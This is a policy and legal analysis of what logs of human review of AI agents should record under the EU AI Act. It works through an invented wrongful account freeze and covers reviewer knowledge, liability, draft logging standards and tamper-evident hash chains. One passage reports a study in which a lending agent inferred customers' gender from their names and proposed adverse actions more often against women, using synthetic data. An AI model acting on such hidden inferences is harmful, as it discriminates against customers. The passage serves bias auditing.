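The table lists seven fields. Those that the AI Act does not require are proposals, based on questions that courts and investigators had to answer in earlier cases.

| Field | What to record | Does the EU AI Act require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information held | Stored facts, computed scores and alerts, with the time the system first held each one | Partly: high-risk systems must log relevant events |
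| Each reviewer's access | What she could reach, what her screen displayed and what she opened | Only the names of people who verify biometric matches |
| Time | Time allowed and spent on the item, and the length of the queue | Not expressly |
| Power to stop the action | Whether her rejection would have worked, and until when | It requires the power for high-risk systems, but not a record for each decision |
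| Decision and reasons | Who or what decided, the answer and the reasons | Not expressly |
| Independence | Whether a reviewer saw a colleague's answer before giving her own | It requires separate checks of biometric matches, but not a record of how they were separate |
| Later discoveries | New, dated entries that leave the original ones unchanged | Not expressly |

A system may hold information that nobody entered. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes an AI agent at a lending company that reads repayment histories and proposes actions such as freezing an account. The company has no record of its customers' gender, but the agent infers it from their names while drafting reminders. The inference appears only in the agent's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working on a task.

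Darapaneni and colleagues generated an artificial log of 6,000 accounts with a built-in bias to show how an audit could find the effect of such inferences. Among customers with similar risk scores, the agent proposed action against those it took for women about 6 percentage points more often. It had guessed wrongly for 902 customers, 314 of whom faced adverse action. The exercise shows that an audit can detect such a bias if the log contains the inferences, but not that real lending agents have it. A reviewer who saw one proposal at a time could not have noticed the pattern, so an auditor may know something that no reviewer does.

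The second field needs separate entries for whether information was available to the reviewer, displayed to them, or opened by them, because each supports a different conclusion. Availability may support a finding of constructive knowledge, but a record that the reviewer opened the information is better evidence of actual knowledge.

### What the logging standards add

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards, and the most relevant ones are still drafts. One is ISO/IEC 24970, a planned international standard on AI system logging. In the draft that the European standards body CEN circulated as *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), logs can include human decisions and user overrides. The draft recommends time stamps and, where applicable, requires technical documentation to specify any interaction with human controllers. The contents list in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), from the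 German standards body DIN, includes clauses on log entries triggered by human oversight and on required and recommended information.

CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a European draft from May 2026, is tied more closely to the Act. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, which could cover a check that a reviewer was supposed to make but didn't. It also has a clause on the people who review biometric matches. But for Article 12, it defines traceability as being able to reconstruct how the system was functioning and verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without showing what any reviewer knew.

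In June 2026, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that the European draft had gone out for consultation. StandICT.eu's undated page *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also labels the international standard a final draft. In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization*, a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, still listed both as under development, along with two documents on human oversight. The catalogue entries for the European versions give publication dates in mid-2027.

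A published European standard will have legal effect under the Act only once it is listed in the EU's official journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will first check whether the standard accurately reflects the law and, if it does, submit it for listing. Regulators will then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the duties it covers.

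### One wrong freeze

Suppose Ana reviews the lending agent's proposals, and Ben can check her approvals before they take effect. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a reviewer who handles about 300 proposals a day, which allows 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The rest of the example is invented.

Leila has a loan and a savings account with the lender. On 20 April the lender changed her loan number from 2207 to 8306, but her automatic payments still used the old number. Her May and June instalments arrived on time and went into a list of unallocated payments, so she appeared to be two months behind. On 4 June the agent proposed freezing her savings.

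| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 1 May and 1 June | System stores two payments quoting loan 2207 as unallocated |
| 4 June, 8.45.00 | Ben opens the unallocated list, which has 60 rows, and closes it after 50 seconds |
| 4 June, 10.14.00 | Agent proposes the freeze because of two missed instalments; it has not retrieved the unallocated list |
| 4 June, 10.14.05 | Ana's screen displays the proposal, "no earlier arrears" and "loan 8306, formerly 2207" |
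| 4 June, 10.14.05 | Unallocated list available to Ana; usual search time 70 seconds; not displayed or opened |
| 4 June, 10.14.05 | Ana can stop the freeze by clicking "Reject" |
| 4 June, 10.14.16 | Ana approves after 11 seconds; reason: "agree" |
| 4 June, 10.14.17 | System notifies Ben that he can cancel the freeze until 10.44; it hides Ana's reason |
| 4 June, 10.44.00 | Ben has not opened the proposal; freeze takes effect |
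| *Added 8 June* | Software raises an alert that the two payments may be Leila's |
| *Added 15 June* | A clerk opens the alert after Leila complains |
| *Added 18 June* | The clerk confirms that Leila had paid, and lifts the freeze |

Ana could have searched the unallocated list within her 96 seconds, but an innocent explanation might also have been in the records of disputes, hardship requests or address changes. If each search took 70 seconds, checking all four places for every proposal would take 23 hours a day. She therefore needed a reason to search the unallocated list for Leila. The new loan number was a clue, since Leila had never missed an instalment before it changed.

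The average of 96 seconds may also understate the time Ana had. If 270 of the day's proposals were easy and took a minute each, she could have spent seven minutes on each of the other 30. An investigator would need the entries for the whole day to tell whether Ana could have slowed down for Leila.

### The same entries under different rules

Leila might rely on collective knowledge, because Ana's screen showed the old loan number and Ben's showed payments quoting it. Together, the two screens showed that Leila had paid. But a court can combine only what Ana and Ben knew, and the log is weak evidence that they knew what was on their screens. Ana approved after 11 seconds, and Ben had less than a second for each row of his list. A court that rejects collective knowledge could still ask why the lender kept unallocated payments off the screen Ana used to decide about missed ones.

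Constructive knowledge is easier to establish against the lender than against Ana. Under the German file rule, the lender would probably count as knowing that Leila had paid, because the payments were clearly worth storing and freezing someone's savings is important enough to justify a 70-second search for them in the records. Whether Ana would also count as knowing depends on whether a reasonable reviewer would have noticed the clue.

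Ben never opened the proposal, so the log should show whether he was required to. It records that he *can* cancel the freeze, but that does not establish a duty. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposed method for auditing groups of AI agents, records such omissions as "duty-indexed absences", which are missing actions tied to an obligation that applied at the time. If Ben had to check every freeze, his entry should read "check required by 10.44, not made". If the second check was optional, "not opened" describes what happened but is not evidence of fault.

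Nothing in the log suggests that Ana was wilfully blind, since haste is not evidence that she suspected the payments existed. A message to Ben saying "She's almost certainly paid, but I'm not opening the list because I have 200 left" would be such evidence. The lender's managers could also be wilfully blind, but evidence of that would be in the history of changes to the screen. If they had removed the unallocated list from the screen in March because reviewers were rejecting too many freezes, the log should show who ordered the change and why.

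Suppose a law gave the lender five days to notify Leila once a person had determined that the freeze was wrong, much as American banks' reporting period starts only when a person reaches a conclusion. The deadline would be 23 June, five days after the clerk confirmed the payments. If the five days ran from the alert instead, the deadline would be 13 June. If the clerk already had reason to know the freeze was wrong when he opened the alert, the deadline might be 20 June. A log that recorded only "error found, June" would not show which deadline applied.

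If Leila sues for negligence, she can use the 11-second approval and the missing search as evidence that the lender was careless, regardless of what anyone knew.

### Has a court divided responsibility?

Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the lender remains accountable for a wrong freeze even if a human approved it. They treat a reviewer's routine approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed. They also state that no court has yet divided responsibility between an AI agent's reviewer and its principal, which here is the lender that delegated the task.

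The claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Settlements are often confidential and many trial rulings go unpublished, so the lack of a well-known example is weak evidence. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, so no civil court divided the blame between the company and Rafaela Vasquez. The Mississippi judges penalised both people who had used AI and lawyers who had failed to check the results. But each penalty was for a person's own breach, not a share of a single loss, and the AI had drafted documents rather than acted on its own.

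A Florida jury came closer to contradicting the claim in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025). A driver using Tesla's Autopilot was looking for a phone he had dropped when his car ran through a junction and killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, which shows that a jury can divide fault between an automated system's maker and the person supervising it. The verdict does not quite contradict the claim, because the driver was using the car for his own journey, not reviewing an agent's actions for Tesla.

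Such rulings are also rare because employment law generally makes an employer liable for the whole loss that an employee carelessly causes at work. Leila can therefore recover everything from the lender without asking a court to decide Ana's share. A court is more likely to have to decide a reviewer's share if the lender hires an outside company to review its agent's proposals and the two companies blame each other.

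A court could divide responsibility under an existing rule. *Operational Agency* (2026) points to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which bases each person's share on the nature of their conduct and its causal connection to the harm. In Ana's case, a court could weigh her 11 seconds against the queue and the missing payment list. It would also have to consider whether the lender had trained her to look for changed loan numbers.

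Ben's share depends on what would have happened if he had checked. Suppose he had a duty to check, and reviewers in his position catch 40% of such mistakes in tests. Leila could then prove that he broke his duty, but not that a check would probably have saved her. If they caught 60%, she might prove both. *AUDITA* keeps these findings separate, so someone can be at fault for a breach without having caused the outcome. Its output is meant as evidence for courts and insurers, not as a division of legal liability.

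### When "displayed" becomes "understood"

The lender's lawyers might argue that Ana knew about the old loan number because it was on her screen. *Sulyma* is a good answer, since people do not necessarily know what is in a document they received. Even if Ana read the screen carefully and noticed the number, she may not have realised that it explained the missing instalments.

The lender could find out how often reviewers understand such a clue by planting test proposals, as in AESIA's forced error mode. If most reviewers miss it, the lender has good reason to change the screen. For example, the software could search for payments under old loan numbers and show the result beside the proposal.

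To get more than automatic agreement, Darapaneni and colleagues recommend having reviewers give their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, asking them to explain why they agree as well as why they disagree, and checking a sample of approvals. These measures take time. Even a 15-second explanation for each of 300 proposals adds 75 minutes to the day, and tired reviewers will probably paste in the same sentence. It makes more sense to ask for reasons only where a mistake would do serious harm, such as when the system proposes freezing someone's savings, and to reduce the queue accordingly.

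If every displayed fact counted against the reviewer, the lender could protect itself by displaying everything. At 240 words a minute, Ana can read about 384 words in 96 seconds. A screen with 2,000 words would take her more than eight minutes to read, yet the log would accurately record that the screen had displayed every fact she needed. The log should therefore preserve the screen as Ana saw it, including its layout and what she had to scroll to find. A court could then count a fact as effectively displayed only if a trained reviewer could find it in the time available.

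*Acting with AI* (2026) applies a similar test to people who use AI agents for themselves. In one example, a user asks an agent to arrange meetings at Davos, and the agent commits the user to a five-figure sponsorship. The time-stamped log is the main evidence, but the critical question is whether the interface gave the user a meaningful chance to verify the commitment before the agent made it. A notice buried among forty routine messages should not count as one.

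### Why a company might prefer not to log

A detailed log can help the people suing the company that keeps it. Suppose a lender faces ten lawsuits a year over wrongly frozen accounts, worth $50,000 each. It loses three if it has no detailed log, because the customers cannot prove how the reviewers worked, but six if it has one, because the log shows that reviewers approved freezes after a few seconds. Keeping the log costs the lender an extra $150,000 a year.

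Courts could reverse this incentive by treating missing records as evidence against the lender. If the lender then lost eight cases without a log, keeping a log would save it $100,000. American federal judges already have a limited power of this kind. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, they can let jurors presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party that should have preserved them for a lawsuit and intended to deprive its opponent of them. But the rule doesn't cover records that a party never created.

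A law could close that gap by requiring logs for decisions that can do serious harm and specifying what happens if they are missing. One fair default would be to presume that the organisation could have found whatever its system held, but that the reviewer did not see it. The organisation controls the log and could rebut either presumption by keeping a good one. The reviewer usually has no say in what the system records, so missing records should not count against her. The presumption in her favour would not excuse her for failing to look if she had a duty to.

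The duty should still be proportionate to the stakes. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 notes that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. Recording every screen may be worthwhile when software freezes people's savings, but not when it sorts routine emails.

How long to keep the log also depends on how serious the harm could be. Where harm is irreversible, the draft of prEN 18229-1 would require providers to plan to keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. This could be much longer than the six-month minimum in the AI Act.

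### Watching the reviewers

A log of what each reviewer opened, and for how long, also tracks the reviewer's working day in detail. Managers could turn it into scorecards like those Cigna sent its doctors, which would be unpleasant for reviewers and make the log less reliable as evidence. If the lender disciplined anyone who spent less than a minute on a proposal, reviewers would learn to leave each one open for a minute before clicking "Approve", and the log would make cursory reviews look careful.

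The lender can limit this by separating the log from performance management. Managers could see team figures, such as the average time per proposal, while only investigators could open an individual's entries, and only after a complaint or for a random audit. The log could identify reviewers by code in everyday use, and an independent office could hold the list matching codes to names. Reviewers should be able to see their own entries and add explanations, for instance that a screen stayed open during a fire drill. European data protection law also covers employees' data, so an employer there needs a lawful purpose for collecting it and must not collect more than that purpose requires.

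Cameras are harder to justify for this kind of work. After the Tempe crash, Uber had a strong reason to monitor where its operators looked, because a few seconds of inattention could kill someone. Eye tracking might show that Ana looked at "formerly 2207", but not that she understood why the number mattered. Planted test proposals are less intrusive and give better evidence of what reviewers notice.

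### Changes after the event

Suppose a manager learns on 18 June that Leila had paid, and changes the log to make it look as if Ana's screen had displayed both payments. Ana would seem far more careless than she was, and the lender could blame her for ignoring them.

A hash chain makes such a change detectable. The software calculates a hash value for each entry together with the hash value of the entry before it:

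$$h_n = H(e_n, h_{n-1}).$$

Here $e_n$ is the new entry, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous hash value and $H$ is the hash function. Altering the entry for 10.14.05 changes its hash value, and therefore every later one. A lender that controls the log could still recalculate the whole chain. But if it sends the latest hash value to an outside auditor every evening, the altered chain will not match the value the auditor received on 4 June. The manager could then change the entry undetected only before that evening's message.

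Janssen warns that proving a log is unaltered does not establish what the log means. It also does not show that the entries are true. If the software records a document as displayed whenever it loads, even when another window covers it, the hash chain will preserve that mistake. Somebody has to test the logging software against what reviewers can see.

Honest corrections should also be recorded separately. The clerk's discovery belongs in a new entry dated 18 June, with his name and the evidence he found, and the entries for 4 June should stay as they were. Otherwise an investigator may judge Ana's decision as if she could have foreseen the outcome. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. For example, "formerly 2207" looks like an obvious warning to anyone who already knows that Leila's payments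 were under her old number.

The lender can test how obvious the mistake was by showing the original screen to reviewers who do not know that a mistake was made. It should mix Leila's case with others in which the freeze was justified, and give the reviewers the same time Ana had. If 45 out of 50 reject the freeze or search for the payments, a court has good reason to say that Ana should have done so too. If only five do, the lender will struggle to show that the mistake was Ana's.
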